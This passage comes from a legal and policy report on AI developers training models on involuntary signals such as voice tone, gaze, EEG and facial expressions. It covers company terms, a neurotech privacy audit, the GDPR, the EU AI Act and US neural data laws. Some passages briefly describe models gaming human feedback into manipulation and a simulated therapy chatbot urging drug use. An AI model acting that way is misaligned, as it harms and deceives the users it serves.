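The terms also make customers responsible for having any consent Hume needs. Marketplace reported that one customer, Lawyer.com, used Hume's technology on its phone line. Under terms like these, someone phoning to find a lawyer would depend on Lawyer.com to mention the training and ask permission. The caller can't reach the opt-out switch, which is in the developer's account. Hume AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) would not help the caller either, because it leaves API data to Hume's agreements with its customers.

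Hume's 2026 terms forbid customers to submit special-category data or protected medical information. A voice service probably can't guarantee this, since a caller may mention an illness at any moment. Hume's marketing has also encouraged medical uses. Its 2024 product page listed diagnosing depression and autism among possible applications, and its developer page describes the company as compliant with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The 2026 terms, however, require customers to acknowledge that the service isn't intended to meet HIPAA's requirements.

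### Happiness as a goal

Hume also supports a nonprofit, the Hume Initiative, that publishes ethical guidelines for this technology. In its *Guiding Principles*, the group asks developers to "avoid treating human emotion as a means to an end". The worry is that an AI system with access to people's emotional behaviour could learn to manipulate them if it is pursuing someone else's goal, such as sales or engagement.

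Optimising for happiness seems to pass this test because happiness is then the goal, but in practice that goal is hard to separate from commercial ones. A call-centre company wants satisfied callers partly because they keep buying. The guidelines also accept emotional expression as one of several proxies for well-being, although expression is often a poor guide to what someone feels. For example, a caller who has given up on a refund may sound calm.

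The guidelines are stricter about consent. They state that developers should deploy the technology only with the ongoing, informed consent of the people it affects, which would include callers. Training on callers' data by default falls short of this standard unless the business that runs the phone line asks for their consent.

### From users' reactions to raters' judgments

In January 2026, Google DeepMind licensed Hume's technology and hired Cowen and several engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Hume continued under a new chief executive and now advertises tools for testing and training other companies' voice systems.

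One of these tools is a reward signal for handling emotion well. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt* argues that models need such a reward because no prompt can make a model notice strain in a voice if its training taught it to ignore tone. Hume builds the reward from audio that human raters have labelled, and argues for keeping it separate from the reward for completing a task. Otherwise a model could gain points by "steamrolling an upset customer" to finish a booking, or by being warm and never finishing it.

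Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes a test of voice systems that Hume developed from more than a million individual ratings. Hume offers the same rating platform to AI developers who want preference data for reinforcement learning.

These ratings are explicit feedback, because the raters know they are judging a recording. Hume's best-documented reward product therefore relies on human ratings, which Cowen had dismissed as superficial two years earlier. Raters can judge well whether an AI's voice sounds warm, because that depends on how listeners hear it. They are probably much worse at judging how a caller felt, as the monologue study by El-Tawil and colleagues suggests.

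Developers who use Hume AI's products could still train a chatbot on involuntary signals by turning the products' output into a reward. In 2024 the company offered a tool that learned to predict an outcome the developer chose, such as the quality of a support call, from recorded voices. Its current homepage advertises a model that can answer questions such as which emotion a customer is showing. Hume's policies about its own training would not show whether a developer had used either one this way.

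### Training on recordings

Other companies reserve the right to train on people's voices. Mistral AI's *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?* says the French company may train on voice messages from its Free, Pro and Student plans unless the user opts out. Sensory makes voice- and face-recognition software, and its policy allows it to train its models, including those that identify people by voice or face. It may keep recordings and the associated biometric data for as long as the training requires.

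Nothing in either policy suggests that the company treats a weary tone of voice as a sign that a chatbot's answer was poor. A company can use the same recording to teach a model to transcribe speech. But the recording contains both the words and the tone, and permission to "train" doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who is happy to help a transcription system recognize their accent may not want a system to learn from their irritation.

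### Headsets and wristbands

Wearers control the Apple Vision Pro by looking at an item and tapping their fingers together. According to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025), the headset doesn't share eye input with apps, websites or Apple, and the eye measurements it takes during setup stay on the device. If so, neither Apple nor an app developer can collect the kind of gaze recordings that Chang and colleagues used to train their reward model. An app still has to receive the wearer's selections, which are deliberate.

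Meta's Quest Pro headset lets more information out. Under Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), the headset deletes its images of the eyes once it has estimated where the wearer is looking. The estimates themselves can leave the device in several ways:

- Meta's servers may process them, for example to animate the wearer's avatar in a multiplayer app.
- Apps receive them live if the wearer gives permission. Outside developers then handle them under their own privacy policies, within limits that Meta sets.
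- Crash logs may contain recent gaze estimates and calibration data.

Wearers can choose to share additional data about how they use the headset, including eye tracking, to help Meta personalise their experience and "improve Meta Quest". The notice doesn't mention training AI, but "improve" is broad enough to include it. In its US privacy policy, Meta gives narrower purposes for the basic eye-tracking feature, such as sharper images and more realistic avatars.

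The crash logs could help to identify the wearer even if they contain no eye images. Calibration produces a set of correction factors for each eye, and these probably reflect the same anatomical differences that helped Lohr and colleagues to identify people by their gaze.

Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025) describes a similar process for faces. The headset turns images of the wearer's face into generic expressions, such as a broad smile or a frown, and then deletes the images. This protects privacy much better than sending video to a server. But deleting the images would not prevent training, because a reward can be based on the smile or frown alone.

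Meta has also relied on removing users' identities from data. Android Authority's *Meta Quest headsets to start collecting 'anonymized' data after next update* (2024) reported that Meta had emailed Quest owners about plans to collect data including eye tracking and hand and body movements. Deleting an account name may not make such data anonymous, since the Beat Saber study identified individual players from their movements alone.

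A headset can track people other than the person who agreed to the tracking. Meta warns in its eye-tracking notice that the headset may process the data of anyone who borrows it while the feature is on. In the UK, Meta lets parents create accounts for children aged 10 to 12 and handles the children's information "much like any other Meta account" (Meta, 2026).

Meta's wristband uses electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles, to let wearers control smart glasses with small hand movements. Meta says it trained its models to recognise gestures using data from "consenting research participants". The movements were mostly deliberate, and the models were trained to interpret commands, not to please the wearer.

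Wristband owners can also contribute data when they report a fault. Meta may ask them to make gestures or write words while the wristband records, and the recording goes to Meta's servers. This is a good moment to ask for consent, because wearers know they are sending data to get the fault fixed. They may not expect that Meta may also use the recording to develop its products.

### The audit of 30 neurotechnology companies

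The broadest evidence on consumer brain sensors comes from the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data. Its report *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) covers 30 companies whose products anyone could buy online. The researchers compared each company's privacy policy and user agreements with international data protection standards, and contacted the companies with questions.

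| Finding | Companies (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Appear to have access to users' neural data, without meaningful limits | 29 |
| Can share personal information with third parties in some circumstances | 20 |
| Are unclear about sharing | 9 |
| Rule out sharing | 1 |
| Explicitly mention neural data in their policies | 13 |
| Let users withdraw consent in some circumstances | 16 |
| Give users a right to delete data | 14 |
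| Publish no relevant privacy policy that buyers can see before purchase | 8 |
| Replied to the researchers | 11 |

The first finding is the most important because a company can't train on recordings it never receives. However, having access to users' recordings doesn't prove that a company trains AI models on them, and the main findings don't include a count of the companies that do.

Genser and colleagues also conclude that 29 of the 30 companies can transfer data to third parties. They count the 20 that reserve the right to share data and the nine whose policies are unclear. Including the unclear policies makes sense for a cautious buyer, because those companies haven't promised not to share data. But the figure doesn't show that 29 companies actually pass on brain recordings. Even the 20 explicit policies refer to "personal information", and many companies never make clear whether that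 includes neural data.

The evidence on selling data is weaker still. Two companies imply that they sell it, four state that they don't, and the other 24 don't say. Twelve warn that users' data may go to a new owner if the business is sold or merges. A much larger AI company could therefore acquire recordings that a user had entrusted to a small headset maker.

Genser and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only policy documents and make no claims about what the companies intend. Their audit also dates from April 2024, and the market is growing fast. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, mapped 271 neurotechnology companies and found a shift since 2018 towards consumer products, including earbuds and glasses with brain sensors. Finding out what any of these companies does with its recordings may take an inspection or a lawsuit, such as the case in Chile against the headset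 maker Emotiv.

### What accepting the terms reveals about users

Hume's terms bind customers who click "I accept" and those who just start using the service. Eight of the companies in the neurotechnology audit gave buyers no relevant privacy policy to read before they paid. A person's acceptance in either situation does not show that they wanted a company to train on their data, or even knew it might.

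Default settings make acceptance even harder to interpret. Suppose that 700 of a product's 1,000 users would be happy to let the company train on their data and 300 would not, but only one in ten in each group ever finds the setting. If training is on by default, 30 people switch it off and the company can train on data from 970. If training is off by default, 70 people switch it on. Support for training would appear to be 97% with the first default and 7% with the second, although 70% of users support it in both cases.

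By default, Mistral can train on voice messages from users of its individual plans, but not on those from users of its Team and Enterprise plans. An individual's voice message can be just as private as a business's, though businesses may have more confidential information to protect.

What people say about a system can also differ from how it affects them. After Wei and colleagues disclosed their hidden sensing, it raised the chatbot's persuasiveness ratings much less than before, but participants' opinions did not clearly shift any less towards the chatbot's. Someone could sincerely say they disapprove of such a system, yet keep using it and be influenced by it.

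Support for protecting brain data appears to be broad. A KFF Health News article in The Colorado Sun reports that neural data bills in Colorado, California and Montana passed unanimously or nearly so. Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, proposed the Colorado law to Cathy Kipp, the legislator who later sponsored it. He recalled that her first words were "Who would be against people owning their own brain data?" Cristin Welle, a professor of neurosurgery, told KFF Health News that contributing neural data to AI training "should be an opt-in, not a given".

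Hardly anyone would answer Kipp's question with "me", so the answers reveal little about what people would do when offered something in return. A person can want to own their brain data and still share it for a better sleep score. A more informative test would clearly ask buyers of the same headset whether the company may train on their recordings, with neither answer preselected and no features lost by refusing. A month later, researchers could ask the buyers what they thought they had agreed to. Even an informed answer might soon be out of date, because new software could extract more from the same recordings, a concern Kipp raised by asking "what can you read from it five years from now".

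## European data protection law and the EU AI Act

In the European Union, a company can't make training on users' data lawful just by reserving the right in its terms. The GDPR has applied since 2018 to organisations established in the EU, and to those elsewhere that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Its drafters weren't thinking about rewards for AI models, so a company that wants to train on gaze or EEG recordings has to work through the law's general questions, starting with whether the recordings are personal data.

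### Personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to a person who could be identified by means someone is reasonably likely to use. A gaze recording stored under a user's account qualifies. So does a single reward value, such as 0.2, if the company can still tell whose reaction produced it.

Once a company replaces names with codes, whether the data is still personal depends on who holds it. In a 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organisation with the key but not for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. A headset maker that passed coded gaze recordings to an AI developer would still be handling personal data. The developer might not be, unless it also had named gaze recordings to compare them with.

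Regulators can reject a company's claim that detailed records are anonymous. In September 2026 the Italian authority fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over a database covering about a million patients. According to a summary republished by Europrivacy (2026), a GDPR certification scheme, each patient had a persistent identifier that allowed tracking over time and, combined with details such as birth year and diagnoses, made it possible to single people out. A distinctive gaze or EEG pattern could also serve as a persistent identifier. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, consulted until 30 October 2026 on draft guidelines for deciding when data count as anonymous.

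### The gap in Article 9

Article 9 protects a list of special categories of data, including health, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual orientation. The list doesn't include emotions, and it covers biometric data only when an organisation processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

Biometric data counts as special-category data only when it is used to identify someone, which leaves a gap for the signals a developer might use as rewards. A face scan that logs a user in is covered, but the biometric rule doesn't apply if the company uses the same camera to record that the user frowned at a chatbot's answer, because it isn't identifying anyone. Even gaze recordings detailed enough to tell thousands of people apart fall outside the rule unless they are used to do so. Data about a person's union membership, which is special-category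 data, therefore gets stronger protection than data about their fear or disgust.

Planned changes to the GDPR would make the gap harder to dispute. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, includes identifying a person and verifying a claimed identity in the notion of biometric data, but reading a person's reaction does neither.

Physiological and neural signals may also be protected as health data, which the GDPR defines as data that reveal information about a person's health status. Its preamble mentions a person's "physiological or biomedical state", which, read literally, could cover any heart rate or EEG recording, or even a blush in a photo. In 2015 the EU's data protection authorities suggested a narrower test, under which raw sensor data become health data when someone could use them, alone or with other data, to draw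 conclusions about a person's health. One pulse reading reveals little, but months of readings alongside the wearer's age and sex may reveal a lot. Under this test, EEG is a strong candidate because of its medical uses, while a webcam's rough estimate of where someone is looking is a weak one.

### Sensitive facts that a company only infers

The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his interests online, which would have meant naming his partner. In 2022 the Court held that Article 9 applied because naming his partner could indirectly reveal his sexual orientation.

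In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court went further. It held that the ban applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban covers the whole batch, even if only one item is sensitive. In 2024 the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might be buying them for someone else.

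National regulators have applied similar reasoning to app use. In October 2026 the Norwegian authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.6 million for processing data about people who used Grindr, a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. The authority treated the mere fact that someone used Grindr as data about their sexual orientation.

These decisions weaken a developer's defence that it only wanted to know whether an answer was good. They also matter more for a chatbot than for a robot arm, because a chatbot's training examples link each reaction to a text. A smile is hardly sensitive by itself, but a smile at an answer praising a political party suggests a political opinion. By the Court's reasoning, the company couldn't rely on the fact that its software might have misread the smile.

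It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends. In the Court's cases, anyone could have drawn the inference from a partner's name or an order for medicine. A raw EEG recording reveals nothing about health until someone analyses it with specialised software, and the Court hasn't decided whether the possibility of such analysis is enough to make the recording special-category data. If it were, nearly every recording of a person would qualify, but the GDPR's preamble says photographs shouldn't systematically count.

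A cautious developer would assume that Article 9 covers EEG data and any reaction to a conversation about health, politics, religion or sex. There is a gap in its coverage, however, for reactions such as a frown during a coding session.

### A legal basis for training

Whatever the category of data, a company needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A company that trains a model could realistically rely on consent, necessity for a contract with the user, or its legitimate interests. Contractual necessity is a poor fit. In the Meta case the Court required the processing to be objectively indispensable to the service, and a chatbot can answer a question without training on the user's pupil measurements.

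Legitimate interests allow a company to process personal data without asking for consent. The company must have a lawful interest, which can be commercial, and the processing must be necessary for it. The company must then weigh its interest against the rights of the people affected.

The necessity requirement would be a serious obstacle to collecting gaze data by webcam. Chang and colleagues found that gaze added little to mouse tracking, and a company with similar results would struggle to show that it needed the webcam. It would also have to explain why it couldn't ask users what they thought.

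The balancing step depends partly on what people expect. In 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on posts that adult users had made public. People who publish a post know that strangers may read it, but they don't choose to disclose a change in their heart rate. People can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but that right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that data from their face is being used to train a system.

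If Article 9 applies, legitimate interests aren't enough, according to the Board's 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping (the automated collection of web pages) for generative AI. Europrivacy reports that sensitive data need both a basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9(2), and that the Board sees no general exemption. The Board does suggest that a 2019 ruling about search engines may help developers who collect sensitive data incidentally, provided they take measures to avoid collecting it. A company that records EEG through electrodes on its users would struggle to show that it collected the data incidentally.

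Few of the exceptions fit a commercial product. One covers data that people have "manifestly made public", which doesn't describe a grimace someone makes while looking at a screen in private. Another covers scientific research with a basis in law. Most companies would therefore need explicit consent.

### What counts as consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it through a clear statement or action. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked isn't consent.

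Several of the arrangements companies use don't count as consent under the GDPR. Hume AI's terms bind people who start using its service, which may form a contract but wouldn't amount to consent to training. Mistral AI's default setting for voice messages can't count as consent either. A company that trains by default has to rely on another legal basis, usually legitimate interests. If the recordings are special-category data, it can't rely on any legal basis unless an exception applies.

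Consent must be specific, which means it has to separate one purpose from another. Someone who lets a tutoring program adapt when they look confused hasn't, by doing so, agreed to help train the next version. A request for permission to "improve our services" would be too vague to cover training a model with a reward based on facial expressions, and few people would guess it meant that.

People must also be able to refuse without losing out. A headset that stopped working for anyone who refused to let their data be used for training would probably fail this test, because the headset can work without that training. In the Meta case, the Court accepted that a company might offer people who refuse an equivalent alternative and, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for it. Consent from employees is doubtful because it is hard to refuse an employer. Donoso's proposal to record annotators' brains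 while they rate answers would have this problem if the annotators were a company's own staff.

Hume's terms make the businesses that use its voice system responsible for obtaining callers' consent, and the Norwegian decision shows the risk of this arrangement. Xandr had relied on invalid consent that Grindr collected. The regulator treated Xandr as a joint controller, a company that shares responsibility for deciding why and how to use the data, and held that each joint controller must check the consent for itself. Hume's position would depend on the facts, but a company that trains its own models on callers' voices would struggle to argue that it was only following a customer's instructions.

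### Stated purposes and withdrawal

A company has to state its purpose when it collects data, and it can't later use the data for an incompatible one. Before reusing its headset's gaze estimates as rewards, for example, Meta would have to consider how closely training relates to the purposes it gave for eye tracking, how sensitive the data are and how training might affect the people concerned. The Board holds that if the original legal basis was consent, a new purpose needs new consent.

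The rules for research are looser. The GDPR treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. The Council's June draft would make clear that private companies can do scientific research and that its results can serve commercial ends, though a company would have to justify case by case that its work counts as scientific research. This could help a developer that wants to reuse recordings of people reading, such as ZuCo. The Board published draft guidelines on research in April 2026, but according to Inside Privacy's *Guidelines 1/2026* (2026), they don't specifically address biometric or health data.

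Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If users can turn training on with one tap, a company can't demand a letter to turn it off. The withdrawal must also take effect. In July 2026 the Italian authority fined the bank BBVA about €5.5 million because one customer kept receiving promotions for seven months after opting out of marketing in the bank's app. The bank had recorded his choice correctly, but a fault stopped it from reaching the system that sent the messages. A company that trains on users' reactions would have to apply each withdrawal to every copy of the recordings.

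After a person withdraws consent, the company must stop using their recordings and normally has to delete them if the person asks. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful. The model still reflects the data it was trained on, and removing one person's influence is technically difficult.

### Reading data from a user's device

A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, protects users' devices. Under Article 5(3), best known for cookie banners, anyone who stores information on a user's device or accesses information already stored there needs the user's consent, whether or not the information is personal. The article makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for access strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested. A company can't rely on legitimate interests instead of consent.

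This rule may protect people from hidden use of their reactions better than Article 9 does. In guidelines finalised in 2024, the Board interprets the rule to cover readings from built-in sensors and results that software calculates on the device and then sends to a server. On this view, a headset that reduced a facial image to the word "frown" and sent only that word to its maker would still need consent, as would a website that logged mouse movements. A company could object that a reading its software has just produced isn't "already stored", and the Court of Justice hasn't settled the point.

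The exception for requested services covers live adaptation more readily than training. A student who turns on a tutor that responds to confusion has requested a service that needs the camera, but hasn't asked the company to train its next model. Article 5(3) gives less protection to people who phone a business, because they transmit their voices in an ordinary call and nobody has to extract anything from their phones.

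Smart glasses add another difficulty because they record people who haven't agreed to anything. France's regulator, CNIL, made them a priority for the G7's data protection authorities in 2026, according to its *G7 DPAs compendium of approaches on smart glasses* (2026). In a statement adopted on 13 October, the Board asked manufacturers to make recording obvious, for instance with bright lights or sounds. Someone who films their family for private purposes falls outside the GDPR, but the manufacturer can't pass its own duties on to the wearer. The manufacturer must also make sure any new use of the data is compatible with the original purpose.

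The Board's main concern is bystanders rather than the wearer's own gaze or pulse. A company could also use bystanders' reactions as rewards in training. For example, it could analyse the face of the person a wearer is talking to in order to judge whether its AI had given the wearer good advice for the conversation. That person could learn about the recording from a warning light, but not about the training.

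### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

Opinion 28/2024, which the Board adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, addresses what happens to a model if a company breaks these rules. The consequences depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's data from it, directly or through prompts, is insignificant.

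If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed personal data and the model isn't anonymous, regulators decide case by case whether the breach also makes later use of the model unlawful. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the earlier breach doesn't affect the lawfulness of running it.

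This could favour companies that train on reactions. A chatbot that learns to reproduce text may memorise someone's address, but when it learns from reactions it receives only a numerical reward for each answer, so it is unlikely to retain anything about a particular reader's pupils. A company could therefore record people's gaze unlawfully, train a chatbot with it, delete the recordings and argue that regulators have no power over the finished product.

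The company could still face a fine. The Board notes that regulators can order a company to delete a dataset or even a model, but such an order must be proportionate. Proportionality would be harder to show if the model contained no personal data. An order to delete a decoder calibrated to one person's EEG would therefore be easier to justify than an order to delete the chatbot it helped to train. How the opinion applies to EEG is less certain, because the Board left special-category data out of it.

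### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part that amends the AI Act is already in force, but the part on data protection is still a proposal. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. The two institutions then have to negotiate a final text with the Commission.

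The Council wants a new article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, calls this "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026) and argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's privacy. The Council's text is less sweeping. According to Cornelißen, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep their right to object. Under the June draft, companies also couldn't rely on legitimate interests where another law explicitly requires consent, as the rule on access to devices does.

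The change would also be smaller than it sounds, since the Board had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interests can sometimes cover AI training. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor said in February 2026 that the new article wasn't needed, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels simplification barely uncertainty for sure*. Schrems still has a point about close cases, because companies might win them more easily once the law names AI as a legitimate interest.

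For involuntary signals, a proposed exception to Article 9 matters more. It would allow special-category data in AI training, but the June draft limits it to data that end up there incidentally, despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A developer that found such data would have to remove them or, if that was impossible or disproportionately hard, prevent any further use. The draft rules out two things that training on reactions would usually involve:

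- The exception doesn't cover special-category data that an AI system acquires directly while people are using it.
- It doesn't apply when the developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose, for example when it deliberately uses sensitive features of someone's voice or image.

A company that recorded EEG to use as a reward would therefore still need explicit consent or another existing exception. Cornelißen similarly describes the October text as allowing sensitive data only when they are left in incidentally, and not when companies collect them on purpose. The exception might help a developer that trained on ordinary voice recordings and later found that some of them revealed an illness.

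White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. The Council also kept the consent rule for access to devices, with clearer exceptions for purposes such as security and a website's own anonymous visitor statistics. None of the exceptions is for AI training, but the one for requested services would include a service's "functions", and a company might argue that learning from its users is one.

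Parliament may want stronger protections. A draft report from two of its committees largely preserved safeguards for people's data rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 closes part of the gap in Article 9 of the GDPR. It defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and omits the GDPR's requirement that the data allow unique identification. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that infers people's emotions or intentions from such data. The preamble's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement, which a developer might want to reward. Pain and fatigue are excluded because the Act treats them as physical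 states.

EEG fits this definition because brain activity is a physiological characteristic. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices also treat EEG as a possible source of biometric data. Some doubt remains because, according to the Act's preamble, "biometric data" should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice could take a narrower view.

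The two laws can give different answers for the same signal. No court has ruled on most of these examples:

| Use | Special-category data under the GDPR? | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a face to an account | Yes | No |
| Labelling a frown as frustration | Not as biometric data, but perhaps because of the conversation's subject | Yes |
| Logging which sentence someone reads | Same as for a frown | No, unless software infers an emotion from it |
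| Detecting from EEG that someone noticed a mistake | Probably, as health data | Probably not, since noticing a mistake isn't an emotion |
| Estimating from EEG whether someone is satisfied | Probably, as health data | Probably |
| Judging someone's mood from the content of their messages | Depends on the messages | No, because the content of text isn't biometric data |
| Predicting a typical reader's gaze from text alone | No, if the text isn't about a person | No |

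As the last row shows, neither law's rules on biometric data cover the use of a predictor like the one behind GazeReward, because the predictor doesn't measure anyone.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Consent doesn't lift the ban. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A school couldn't use a tutoring program that treated pupils' smiles as rewards. A student who used the same program at home, independently of any school, would probably fall outside the ban.

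The Commission's guidelines apply the ban to a call centre that tracks its employees' anger, but not to one that tracks its customers' anger. Employees and customers speak on the same call, so a business using software such as Hume's would have to make sure the software analysed only the customer.

The ban could also affect plans to collect reactions from paid annotators instead of users. If an AI company measured its annotators' satisfaction through EEG or webcams, it would be inferring emotions at work. The company might argue that a brain signal for how much someone values an answer isn't an emotion, or that the Act's exclusion for pre-release research and development applies, but neither argument is certain to succeed. The company could avoid the problem by asking annotators to rate the answers instead.

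Outside workplaces and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, as Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* reports. A duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating has applied since August 2026, but it does not require their consent.

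The EDPB (2026) said that it and the Commission planned to publish joint guidelines in 2026 on how the AI Act interacts with data protection law.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act also bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

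This probably leaves out the kind of hidden sensing tested by Wei and colleagues. A company that secretly fed users' bodily signals to a persuasive chatbot might well be using a deceptive technique, but a shift of about half a point in someone's opinion of social media is unlikely to count as significant harm. A therapy chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs, as one did in simulations by Williams and colleagues, would be a much clearer case.

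The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems can apply even if the developer didn't intend to distort people's behaviour, because it covers systems with that effect as well as those with that objective. The Commission recognises in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback during training, which is the main danger of rewarding a model for bodily reactions. Proving a violation would still be difficult, because a regulator would have to connect a pattern in the model's behaviour to a particular decision and then to the harm.

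A related ban covers only systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A chatbot might learn from someone's pulse that they are easy to persuade when tired, but tiredness is not one of the listed causes.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, including the gap in protection for biometric data that isn't used to identify anyone. It has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban on emotion inference at work, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has relied more on warnings. In 2022 it advised organisations to assess the risks to the public before using emotion analysis. Stephen Bonner, then a deputy commissioner, said these technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever". In a 2023 report on neurotechnology, the regulator warned that systems could discriminate against people whose brain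 patterns differ from those in the training data. It also noted that UK law doesn't list neural data as a special category, so a company that uses brain recordings without identifying anyone or revealing their health may not need to meet the stricter conditions.

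## Neural data laws in the United States

Six American states have passed laws that, unlike the GDPR and UK law, protect neural data by name. Colorado and California passed theirs in 2024, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont and Delaware in 2026. Most added neural data to the category of sensitive data in a general consumer privacy law, alongside health conditions and religious beliefs. The definitions differ so much that an EEG recording can require opt-in consent in one state and count as ordinary personal data in another.

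### Five definitions of neural data

*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares the first four neural data laws. Vermont's later definition of neural data matches Connecticut's. In the table, "central" refers to the brain and spinal cord, and "peripheral" refers to the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body.

| State and start date | Nervous system | Data inferred from non-neural signals | Only if used to identify someone? | Rule for using the data | Enforcer |
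|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Central and peripheral | Not mentioned | Yes | Opt-in consent | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California, January 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excluded | No | Right to limit use | Attorney general and state privacy agency |
| Montana, October 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes "nonneural information" | No | Opt-in consent | Attorney general |
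| Connecticut, July 2026 | Central only | Not mentioned | No | Opt-in consent, and the use must be necessary | Attorney general |
| Vermont, January 2028 | Central only | Not mentioned | No | Opt-in consent, and the use must be necessary | Attorney general |

Colorado's law protects neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, for identification. This limit applies to all "biological data", the category in which the law places neural data, and it leaves the same gap as Article 9 of the GDPR. A company would need people's consent to log them in by their EEG, but this rule wouldn't apply if it used the same headset to find out whether they liked a chatbot's answer. Victory doubts that the law covers many consumer products, because companies don't currently use neural data to identify people.

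Montana's legislature put its neural data rules into a genetic privacy law, which applies to organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Read literally, the law doesn't cover a headset maker that handles no genetic data. Victory suggests that the legislators may have carried over this limit by accident.

### Four signals under the five laws

The next table shows whether each law would protect a signal as neural data if a company used it to judge an answer without identifying anyone. The entries are based on the wording of the laws, not on court rulings, and the Montana row assumes that the state's law applies to the company.

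| State | EEG | Muscle-sensing wristband | Pupil size | Smile on camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No | No | No | No |
| California | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Montana | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Connecticut | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Vermont | Yes | Probably not | No | No |

The wristband is the hardest case. California's law covers the peripheral nervous system, which signals muscles to contract, but a company could argue that muscle activity is non-neural information from which it only infers nerve activity. Montana's law explicitly excludes "motor activity", pupil dilation and breathing rate as downstream physical effects of neural activity. Connecticut and Vermont leave out peripheral nerves, though another Connecticut bill from 2025, *Substitute Bill No. 1356*, covered both the central and peripheral nervous systems.

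These exclusions could also affect brain sensors. An fNIRS headband relies on blood flow, which is arguably a downstream effect of neural activity. A company could therefore claim that Montana's exclusion applies, or that California's does because the neural information is inferred. Connecticut and Vermont have no such exclusion, and their definition includes "any information" generated by measuring the central nervous system's activity. Their laws therefore cover less data from wristbands but may cover more from brain sensors.

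None of the five laws treats a smile as neural data, and the rules on biometric data don't cover it either. Connecticut and Vermont exclude data generated from a photograph or recording from biometric data unless a company generates it to identify a specific person. The exclusion applies to tone of voice in audio recordings, even though Vermont lists "vocal biomarkers" as biometric data.

A smile can still be sensitive data, for example if a company uses it to identify a mental health condition or knows that the person is a child. Otherwise it is ordinary personal data. Vermonters will be able to ask for a copy of such data, have it deleted, and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising. They won't have a general right to opt out of its use in AI training.

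### Consent and its limits

California doesn't require companies to get permission before using neural data. Consumers can tell a company to limit its use, but only if they know they can. As Victory points out, the extra protection applies only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about a consumer. A company that rewarded a chatbot for not triggering error-related potentials in users might argue that it was learning about the chatbot's mistakes, not about the user. That argument would be weaker if the EEG measured satisfaction, because what satisfies a user is a fact about that user.

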